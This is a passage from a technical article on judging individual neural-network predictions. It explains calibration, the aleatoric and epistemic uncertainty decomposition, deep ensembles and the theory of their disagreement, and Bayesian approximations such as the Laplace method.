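# Deep ensembles, Bayesian approximations and support-based justification: ways to judge a neural network's individual predictions

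## What does it mean for a network to be uncertain about one prediction?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and its makers usually judge it by its accuracy on test examples outside the training set. Test accuracy measures performance across many inputs, but a doctor with one scan needs a reason to trust or set aside the answer for that scan. With deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations, the reason comes from other networks that fit the same training data. Support-based justification, the idea behind the "epistemic classifier", uses the training examples close to the input instead.

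### From input to confidence score

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. The commonest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input are its activations, which serve as the network's internal representation of that input. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit z. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

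pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the largest p, and that value is the softmax confidence. The confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

### Why averages do not vouch for one case

Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't make them match the frequency of correct answers. This match is called calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the predictions with confidence p is correct. For example, of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. They found that the deep networks of their day were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an average confidence far above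 its accuracy, while an older 5-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. This changes the confidence but not the accuracy, as Minderer and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

The 2017 finding no longer describes networks in general. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Vision Transformers, a newer design for images, tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on data like the training data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that corrections applied after training improve calibration on familiar data, but help less as the data become less familiar and make calibration worse in extreme cases.

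A perfectly calibrated classifier can still give the wrong probability for an individual case. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. If everybody in one half of the group has cancer and 20% of the other half do, then 0.6 is right for the group but wrong for every person in it. The paper calls this error the grouping loss. For the usual scoring rules, a classifier's expected loss is the sum of a calibration loss, the grouping loss and an irreducible loss that even the true probabilities would incur. A calibration check measures only the calibration loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss and found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

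According to an older result, guarantees for individual inputs are impossible in general. Any method that judges a single prediction therefore has to make an assumption, for instance that inputs close to one another tend to share a label.

### High confidence far from the training data

A ReLU network's softmax confidence need not drop when an input resembles nothing in the training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They showed that when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1.

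A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin through x can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one, where each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this near-certainty, because the gap still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant.

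Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the experiments suggest that the range gives little protection. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the network still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%, on all four datasets tested. The result was milder for real but unfamiliar pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.95 on its own test images to 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, but 0.80 is still too high to serve as a warning.

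The defect comes from the architecture, not from classification itself. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of terms that fade with distance from the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. For ordinary networks, they tried extra training on noise images, penalizing the highest confidence found near each image. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers to 0.26, but its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10, was unchanged at 0.76. The later paper *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. This settles the limiting case, but unfamiliar inputs close to the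 training data are harder to handle and more likely to occur in deployment.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network may give a prediction a confidence of 0.5 for different reasons. A scrawled digit may be halfway between a 1 and a 7, so that careful readers split evenly over it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the true label probabilities are known, because the input does not determine the label. The digit may instead come from a script that is missing from the training set. The uncertainty is then epistemic, which means it comes from what the model has not learned.

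The usual way to separate the two numerically starts from several predictors instead of one. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Average the predictors' probabilities and take the entropy of the average. It obeys an exact identity:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

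The expected entropy is the average of the predictors' entropies. The mutual information measures how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which predictor is the right one. It is zero when all predictors give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The standard interpretation is that expected entropy is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and mutual information is the epistemic part.

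Four predictors and two classes are enough to see the identity at work:

| Probability of class A from the four predictors | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |

The average is the same in both rows, so it can't be used to tell the two situations apart. In the second row, anyone who had trained only one of the four networks would see a confidence of 0.99 and no sign of the conflict. The decomposition also depends on the choice of predictors. If all four make the same mistake, the mutual information is zero and doesn't reveal it. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the decomposition a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

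### The dispute over the distinction

Some researchers doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty are well defined. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers an extreme version of the table's second row, in which a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one giving probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible. If it depends on how far the input lies from the training data, the example doesn't include enough information to determine it.

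Researchers also disagree about how to classify model bias, the error that remains when the chosen kind of model cannot represent the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. It could be called aleatoric because more data will not remove it, or epistemic because a better model will. In *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that it is epistemic and that common methods miss it.

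Another objection is that, in practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates often carry nearly the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tried. The aleatoric estimates also detected out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, about as well as the epistemic estimates designed for that purpose.

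The sharpest disagreement is over whether epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, as textbooks commonly define it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, pointed out that what is removable depends on how one gathers the new data, and that mutual information only estimates the removable part, sometimes badly. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turned the first point into a proof. Suppose that inputs come from two regions and that a single hidden fair coin flip decides the label everywhere in region 1. All training examples come from region 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden one. The uncertainty about a label in region 1 is then one full bit, and all of it is mutual information, because knowing the hidden flip would settle the label. A million more examples from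 region 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but one labelled example from region 1 would remove it. Mutual information therefore classes it as epistemic, although the textbook definition does not.

One could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. Young accepts this repair but notes that many systems follow the stricter reading, since they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. The example is artificial because it keeps the two regions completely separate. If a small share of the training examples comes from region 1, the uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate, but Young shows that it barely changes until the share is large enough for the sample to contain about one such example. Calibration checks don't reveal the problem, because a prediction of 0.5 in region 1 is correct on average over the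 hidden coin. Young has further theorems on why ensemble disagreement can fail to track this uncertainty. The definition of epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge still stands, but "collect more data" doesn't follow from "epistemic" unless one also says where the data should come from.

### How to score an uncertainty estimate

Three yardsticks recur in the experiments. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins:

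ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel within a bin, so this measure tends to understate the true miscalibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites this finding by Kumar and colleagues as a reason to use a second measure.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score ranks cases. For detecting errors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A score with a fairly high AUROC can still filter poorly. In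 Hein and colleagues' experiment with house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's plain confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that let through 95% of the familiar images also let through 78% of the house numbers.

Accuracy at a given acceptance rate is the measure closest to actual use. The acceptance rate is the share of predictions that a method accepts as reliable. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and a method accepts the 800 it rates safest. If 784 of those are right, accuracy at an 80% acceptance rate is 98%, against 90% with no filter. A method that accepts very few predictions can look excellent on accuracy alone, so the two figures should be reported together. Which method ranks best can also depend on the measure. Kirchhof and colleagues report, again from Mucsányi's tests, that the estimator with the best AUROC for errors did not have the best accuracy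 across acceptance rates.

The methods test different things about an input. Ensembles and Bayesian approximations test whether other networks fitted to the same data would agree on it, while support-based justification tests whether the training examples near it have the predicted label.

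## How do deep ensembles turn disagreement into uncertainty, and when does that fail?

The most direct way to check whether other networks would give the same answer is to train some. A deep ensemble trains several networks of the same design on the same data, each starting from different random weights, and averages their predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in 2017. It requires more training runs but no special architecture, and it is still a common baseline for new ways of estimating uncertainty.

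### The recipe

The recipe begins with the choice of a loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting a network's weights. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. For classification, the usual choice is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose 70% of inputs of some kind belong to class A and the rest to class B. Giving class A a probability of 0.7 produces an expected log loss of 0.61, while giving it 0.9 produces 0.76, so training on enough such inputs pushes the prediction towards 0.7. For regression, where the target is a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target under the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

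The next step is to train M copies of the network, often five or ten. Each copy starts from its own random weights and goes through the whole training set in its own random order. To make the predictions vary smoothly around the training examples, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added an optional step called adversarial training, in which each network also trains on inputs with small changes that increase its loss. Later accounts often leave this step out. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes the copies as differing only in the random seed, the number that controls the initial weights and the shuffling.

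For a new input, one averages the members' probabilities. The disagreement is the mutual information from the entropy decomposition. For regression, the variance splits in a similar way:

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ)²

Here μₘ and σₘ² are the mean and variance from member m, and μ is the average of the means. The average of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

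Averaging also improves the prediction itself. If two members give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 on average, but the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. The loss of the averaged prediction never exceeds the members' average loss, and the two are equal only when all members give the true label the same probability. The better prediction and the warning therefore both depend on disagreement, so an ensemble of M members that always agree takes M times as much computation as a single network with no benefit.

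### Why members differ away from the training data

A modern network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training set, so many settings of the weights reach almost the same low loss. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape over all possible weights, the landscape has many valleys, or basins. Training moves downhill from a random starting point, so different starts tend to end in different basins. In 2019, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan proposed that deep ensembles succeed because they cover several basins, whereas weights sampled around the end point of a single run all come from one.

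An ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends on its members computing different functions, and members in different basins don't always do so. If two hidden units trade places along with all their connections, the weights change but the network computes the same function. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found something similar in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* When they averaged the members' weights into a single network, it generally performed worse than one member, as one would expect if the members had ended in different basins. Yet the members' predictions were nearly identical.

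A model with two weights shows how ensemble members come to differ. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training set consist of a single example with input (1, 0) and target 1. Gradient descent changes only w₁, because the zero input keeps w₂ from affecting the loss. Every member therefore ends with w₁ = 1 and its initial w₂. For the input (3, 0), all members predict 3. For (1, 1), each predicts 1 plus its own initial w₂, so they disagree. The disagreement appears where the training example gives no information, as it should in a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But its size is the spread of the initial values of w₂, which the programmer chose before seeing any data.

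Deep ensembles rely on the assumption that different random seeds sample the functions that the data don't rule out, and that the spread of these samples matches how much the data leave undetermined. Two theorems in Young's June 2026 preprint test this assumption.

### A spread inherited from the initial weights

One theorem extends the two-weight example to any linear model with more weights than training examples. Young assumes targets without noise, initial weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation α, and gradient descent with very small steps. Training leaves untouched the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all training inputs. The ensemble's variance at a query x is then exactly

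α² · ‖Px‖²

where Px is the component of x outside the span of the training inputs, meaning the part that no weighted sum of those inputs can reproduce.

The correct variance depends on what one believed about the true weights beforehand. If they come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the exact Bayesian variance at x is τ² · ‖Px‖², so the ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². With τ = 1, an initial scale of 0.1 gives 1% of the correct variance, and an initial scale of 10 gives 100 times the correct variance. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. Over initial scales from about 0.03 to 10, the formula's median relative error was 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance matched the Bayesian one only where α equalled τ.

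In the linear model, the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every query, so the ensemble ranks queries by uncertainty exactly as the Bayesian calculation does. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the optimisation procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty is therefore too harsh for this model, since a measure such as AUROC depends only on the ranking. The wrong scale matters when someone sets an absolute threshold or compares epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. The ranking is also only as good as the prior, which here treats all weights alike. Unlike the linear model, a deep network has an internal representation, which changes during training.

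### A spread that training removes

Young's other theorem describes the opposite failure, using a noisy version of the two-region example. The query's label in region 1 now matches the hidden coin only 90% of the time, and the training examples from region 0 still carry no information about the coin. If the coin's value is unknown, both labels are equally likely, and the uncertainty is 0.693 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Knowing the coin's value would still leave 0.325 nats of noise. The difference, 0.368 nats, is epistemic.

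If an ensemble sampled the two possibilities faithfully, half its members would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9, and its disagreement would be 0.368 nats. Young instead trained networks on a long series of small datasets, each with its own hidden coin. The networks received the 12 uninformative labels of one dataset as input and learned to predict the label of the query. Over many such datasets, a prediction of 0.5 has the lowest expected log loss, so every well-trained member approaches 0.5 and the disagreement almost disappears. In an ensemble of eight networks with 32 hidden units each, the average disagreement over ten repetitions fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

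The ensemble's prediction of 0.5 is right for anyone who doesn't know the coin, so it isn't overconfident. But the decomposition wrongly treats all the uncertainty as aleatoric, as if nothing could settle the label, when a labelled example from region 1 would be very informative. The proper scoring rule contributes to this error by training every member to predict 0.5, which removes the disagreement that a faithful sampler would have shown.

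The theorem assumes a unique best predictor and a training procedure that approaches it. Those conditions suit networks that learn from many datasets and take a whole dataset as input, such as prior-fitted networks, which researchers train on synthetic data. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on a single dataset, and nothing in its loss determines the predictions in region 1. Young places it closer to the linear case, and expects practical ensembles, with early stopping and tuned initial weights, to fall between the two extremes. Neither theorem covers a deep network trained on one dataset, and the experiments in this single-author preprint are all synthetic, so whether ordinary ensembles lose their disagreement has to be measured.

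### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether disagreement at least changes in the right direction. They required epistemic uncertainty to fall as the training set grows and to rise as the model becomes more flexible, because a more flexible model leaves more functions possible. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, on between 0.5% and 100% of the training data. For the two photographic datasets, the inputs were features from a larger pretrained network.

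The requirement that disagreement rise with model size failed almost everywhere. Disagreement rose in none of the steps to a larger network on handwritten digits, and in 15% of them on CIFAR-10. The requirement about data held in every step on the digits and in 88% of steps on house numbers, but in only 42% on CIFAR-10. Fellaji and colleagues found similar trends in two other kinds of uncertainty estimate, so the problem isn't limited to ensembles.

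How serious these violations are depends on how well founded the requirements are. Fellaji and colleagues prove the data requirement for exact mutual information, which cannot rise, on average, when new examples arrive if the labels are independent once the model's parameters are known. They infer that the violation comes from the ensemble's poor approximation of the Bayesian posterior, not from mutual information as a measure. Young proves that, in one construction, every new example from the training region increases the epistemic term. The two results are compatible because Young's term counts only the uncertainty about which of two rules generated the data, and leaves out the uncertainty about the particular function drawn under that rule. The labels are then still related after the rule is known, so the condition of the first proof doesn't hold. The proof by Fellaji and colleagues is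 the relevant one for an ensemble, where disagreement is about whole networks.

The requirement about size has weaker support. In Bayesian linear regression with k uncorrelated features and n examples, the average epistemic variance is k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²), where σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight and σ² is the noise variance. This grows with k only because each added weight has the same prior variance as the others. Common ways of initialising neural networks make the weights smaller as the layers become wider, so a wider network does not necessarily start with a wider range of functions. It is still surprising that disagreement declines with width, and Fellaji and colleagues do not explain why.

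Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation that starts from a case where the decline is unavoidable. Kirsch sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's average prediction as a single member. With 24 groups of one, this is the ordinary ensemble. With two groups of twelve, each group's average lies close to the overall average, so the groups hardly disagree. The total disagreement among the 24 networks, which is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the average disagreement within them, stays the same. Grouping shifts disagreement from between the groups to within them, where the group averages don't reveal it. As the groups grew, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images slowly declined.

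A wide network may resemble such a group, since its layers add up the contributions of many units. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the hidden layers became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then trained ten masks on a single wide network, each keeping a different subset of the weights while still fitting the training set. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. This is limited support for the explanation, because the masks were trained with a reward for diversity, which might have produced the disagreement even in a network without a hidden ensemble. Kirsch accepts that the result doesn't prove the explanation.

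Kirsch also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, claiming that they all converge to the same function whatever their initial weights. This is hard to reconcile with Young's linear theorem. In the infinite-width limit, a network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, and in such a model the random part of the initial function remains after training wherever the data don't constrain it.

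A drop in disagreement did not always make the ensemble worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Kirsch's experiment with digits and clothing, the AUROC rose slightly as the networks got wider, because disagreement fell on both kinds of picture and their order by disagreement was largely preserved. Kirsch notes that a separate preprint by Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection became markedly worse for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The size of the disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks inputs, and one has to check the ranking on each kind of data.

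### Graph networks

The broadest evidence that ensemble members can agree too much comes from graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules and road maps. They use message passing, in which each node of the graph repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. Vieira and colleagues compared ensembles of five with single networks on eight datasets, measuring the relative increase in the typical probability assigned to the true answer. The increase was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a maximum of about 14%, compared with around 20% in earlier work on images. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

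Even these gains owed little to better uncertainty estimates. In the regression tasks, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's averaged prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. Almost all of the gain remained on two of the three datasets they tested this way, so it came from a more accurate mean. When they shifted the test data away from the training data, which should have increased disagreement between members, the gain stayed below 3%.

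On one task, predicting traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network, the ensemble scored worse than a trivial rule that gives every location the same mean and variance. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for the trivial rule and 2.51 for a single network. The ensemble predicted the means more accurately than the rule did, so its poor score came from its variances, which were much too small. A Bayesian version of the network scored 1.32, and a Gaussian process on the graph, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, scored 0.98.

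Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to message passing. Because each node mixes in its neighbours' numbers, predictions change little from one node to the next. Take one member's deviation from the ensemble average. It is close to zero at the training nodes, since all members fit the same labels there, and it changes little between neighbours, so it can't become large at any node that the graph connects well to the training nodes. If the members fit the training labels exactly, the argument gives the bound

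total epistemic variance ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

The energy of a set of predictions is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring nodes. In the bound, ρ is a limit on the members' average energy, and E is the lowest energy of any set of predictions that fits the training labels. The number λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Disagreement can be large only if ρ is well above E or some nodes are poorly connected.

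Agreement of this kind is misleading unless the true labels are as smooth as the predictions. The dataset with the largest gain fits this reading, because neighbouring nodes in it tend to differ. But the bound applies only to predictions at nodes and doesn't account for the course of training, so it can't explain why a Bayesian network of the same family did much better on the traffic data.

### A statistical case for random seeds

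Deep ensembles have worked well on images, which is puzzling if the random start is an accident of programming. Jain and Bates (October 2025) look for a reason in the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates collecting new data by randomly reweighting existing data. Their version trains a network on each of many reweighted training sets and computes the mutual information among the predictions. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the exact Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

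Their analysis also gives an approximate formula for mutual information. With two classes, it is roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. A standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.005 nats if p is 0.5, but 0.026 nats if p is 0.95. The same spread adds about five times as much mutual information when the label is nearly certain, because a better model could then remove most of the doubt.

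In a neural network, the bootstrap estimate mixes two influences, since each training run has its own data weights and its own seed. Jain and Bates separate them into a resampling part, which reflects the choice of data, and a seed part, which is the disagreement among networks trained on the same reweighted data. A deep ensemble measures something very close to the seed part. They compared the quantities on four tasks, using the slopes of fitted lines as average ratios:

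| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble disagreement ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble disagreement with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 900 training images) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger than the resampling part in every task. By these ratios, a deep ensemble misses the resampling part, roughly a sixth to a third of the bootstrap estimate, but captures most of the rest. Jain and Bates think this is why deep ensembles succeed.

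The networks in the experiments don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that a single setting of the weights matches the truth and that enough data will identify it. If training then found the best fit every time, the seed would make no difference and the seed part would be zero. In the experiments the seed part dominates, so the proof can't establish that disagreement between seeds measures missing knowledge in these networks. Jain and Bates say that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. They also suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than further data would. That suggestion needs care, because adding members makes the average steadier without teaching any member anything new about the input.

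### Building disagreement in

Several methods accept that random seeds may give too little disagreement, or the wrong kind, and add another source. Fellaji and colleagues start from the observation that their ensembles disagreed too little when data were scarce, although that is when epistemic uncertainty should be highest. Their "conflictual loss" gives each member a slight preference for a class of its own. The member assigned to class c minimises

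−Σ [log p(y | x) + λ log p(c | x)]

over the training examples, with λ = 0.05. This amounts to adding one fake example of class c for every 20 real ones. With little data, the preferences pull the members apart, and with more data the real labels should outweigh them.

The modified ensembles met the data requirement in at least 97% of steps on all three datasets and the size requirement in at least 96%, although the researchers designed the loss only for the data requirement. Averaged over all network and training-set sizes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%, about the same as for the plain ensemble, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.69 to 0.74. But the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for networks trained on handwritten digits, and the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.83 to 0.78 for those trained on house numbers.

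The mixed results may arise partly because, in the formula, the number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones, so their influence never disappears. At an input whose label is certain, the best prediction for a member with a different favourite class still gives its favourite a probability of λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.05. With ten classes and ten members, this leaves a disagreement of about 0.1 nats at such inputs. More disagreement is an improvement only if it is greatest on inputs where the training data provide little evidence about the label.

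Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train each ensemble member to handle a different degree of change between the training and test data. The usual loss treats all training examples equally, which is sensible if the test data resemble the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss under unfavourable changes in the mix of examples. Each member computes its loss on a batch of examples and learns only from those with the highest loss. With five members and batches of 128, the members learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples. The member that uses all 128 is trained in the usual way, while the others put more weight on difficult examples, which may belong to groups that are rare in the training set.

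The method also replaces mutual information with a measure based on a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities from any member form an interval, and the credal set contains every distribution that stays within these intervals. Epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Suppose three members give class A, one of two classes, probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The entropy then ranges from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the credal measure is 0.50 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.06 bits. The credal measure depends only on the extreme members, regardless of how many others lie between them.

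Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 members on CIFAR-10 and tested how well they detected CIFAR-100 images. Combining a new training method with a credal measure of uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.906 for a plain ensemble to 0.925. The new training with mutual information gave 0.916. Applying the credal measure to a plain ensemble also gave 0.916, so about half of the improvement required no retraining.

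A further test casts some doubt on the rationale for the training. When even the most selective member learned from 90% of each batch instead of 50%, the results for five-member ensembles barely changed. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to its setting. But if the gain came from preparing for different degrees of change, one would expect it to shrink when the members prepare for nearly the same degree. The hardest examples could also be mislabelled, but when the researchers corrupted 10% and 20% of the training labels, their method still did better than one that reweighted examples at random. Reweighting can't go beyond the training set, however, so in Young's two-region example no choice of weights would provide information about region 1.

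Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed a different remedy, randomised prior functions, in 2018. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and one with fixed random weights. Near the training data, the trainable network can compensate for the fixed one. Farther away, it doesn't have to, so the members still disagree because their fixed networks differ. A related technique, anchoring, penalises each member for moving away from its own random starting weights, so that it moves only as far as the data require.

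Young connects the linear theorem to earlier literature, according to which an ensemble yields samples from the Bayesian posterior if its initial weights come from the prior and training anchors each member to its own initial weights. In the linear formula, this means setting α equal to τ, which makes the ensemble's variance equal the Bayesian variance at every query. The initial scale then represents an assumption about which functions were plausible before training, and someone has to choose it on those grounds. If τ is badly chosen, the ensemble reproduces the posterior of the wrong prior.

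## What do Bayesian approximations assume about the networks that could have been learned?

In a Bayesian neural network, the prior is an explicit part of the model instead of a side effect of the starting weights. The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over the weights w that expresses which networks seemed plausible before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

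p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels, and p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior a proper distribution. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages over all networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. A deep ensemble roughly approximates it by averaging a few trained networks instead of computing the integral. The entropy decomposition applies to networks drawn from the posterior as it does to ensemble members.

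A Bayesian method's uncertainty estimate depends on the prior, the likelihood and how well the average over the posterior can be computed, and a bad estimate may come from any of the three. The usual prior gives each weight its own normal distribution with mean zero. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights is then a search for the most probable weights under the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The usual likelihood multiplies the softmax probabilities of the training labels, which assumes that the labels are independent given the weights and that each example counts exactly once. The posterior also depends on p(D), an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute this integral for a modern network, so practical methods replace the posterior with something simpler.

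### A normal distribution around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and treats its weights as the peak of the posterior. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on that peak. The covariance matrix Σ of this distribution is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. Where the loss curves steeply, the data pin the weights down and the variance is small. The variance of the output at x is then approximately

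J Σ Jᵀ

where J is the row of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight.

The earlier two-weight model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the calculation. Let each weight have a prior variance of 1, and let the only training example now have input (1, 1), target 2.1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The most probable weights are both 1. The Hessian has 11 on its diagonal and 10 elsewhere, so Σ has 11/21 on its diagonal and −10/21 elsewhere. Because the model is linear, J is the input and the approximation is exact. At the training input the variance is 0.095. At (1, −1) it is 2, the same as before training, because the example gives no information about the difference between the weights.

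For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ignores the entries that link different layers and writes each layer's part as a product of two much smaller matrices. The paper's detector draws boxes around objects for a self-driving car and describes each box by nine numbers, so computing J for 50 boxes would take 450 backward passes through the network. The method instead perturbs the weights k times and estimates the variances of all boxes from k + 1 forward passes. It leaves the original predictions unchanged, so it can be used with a detector that engineers have already tested for safety and may no longer alter.

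Applying the approximation only to the last layer and keeping the other weights fixed takes less computation. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this leaves out any uncertainty about the internal representation.

### What independent weights leave out

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions and searches for the member q closest to the posterior p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average of log(q/p) under q). In the mean-field version, every weight has an independent normal distribution with its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of trainable parameters.

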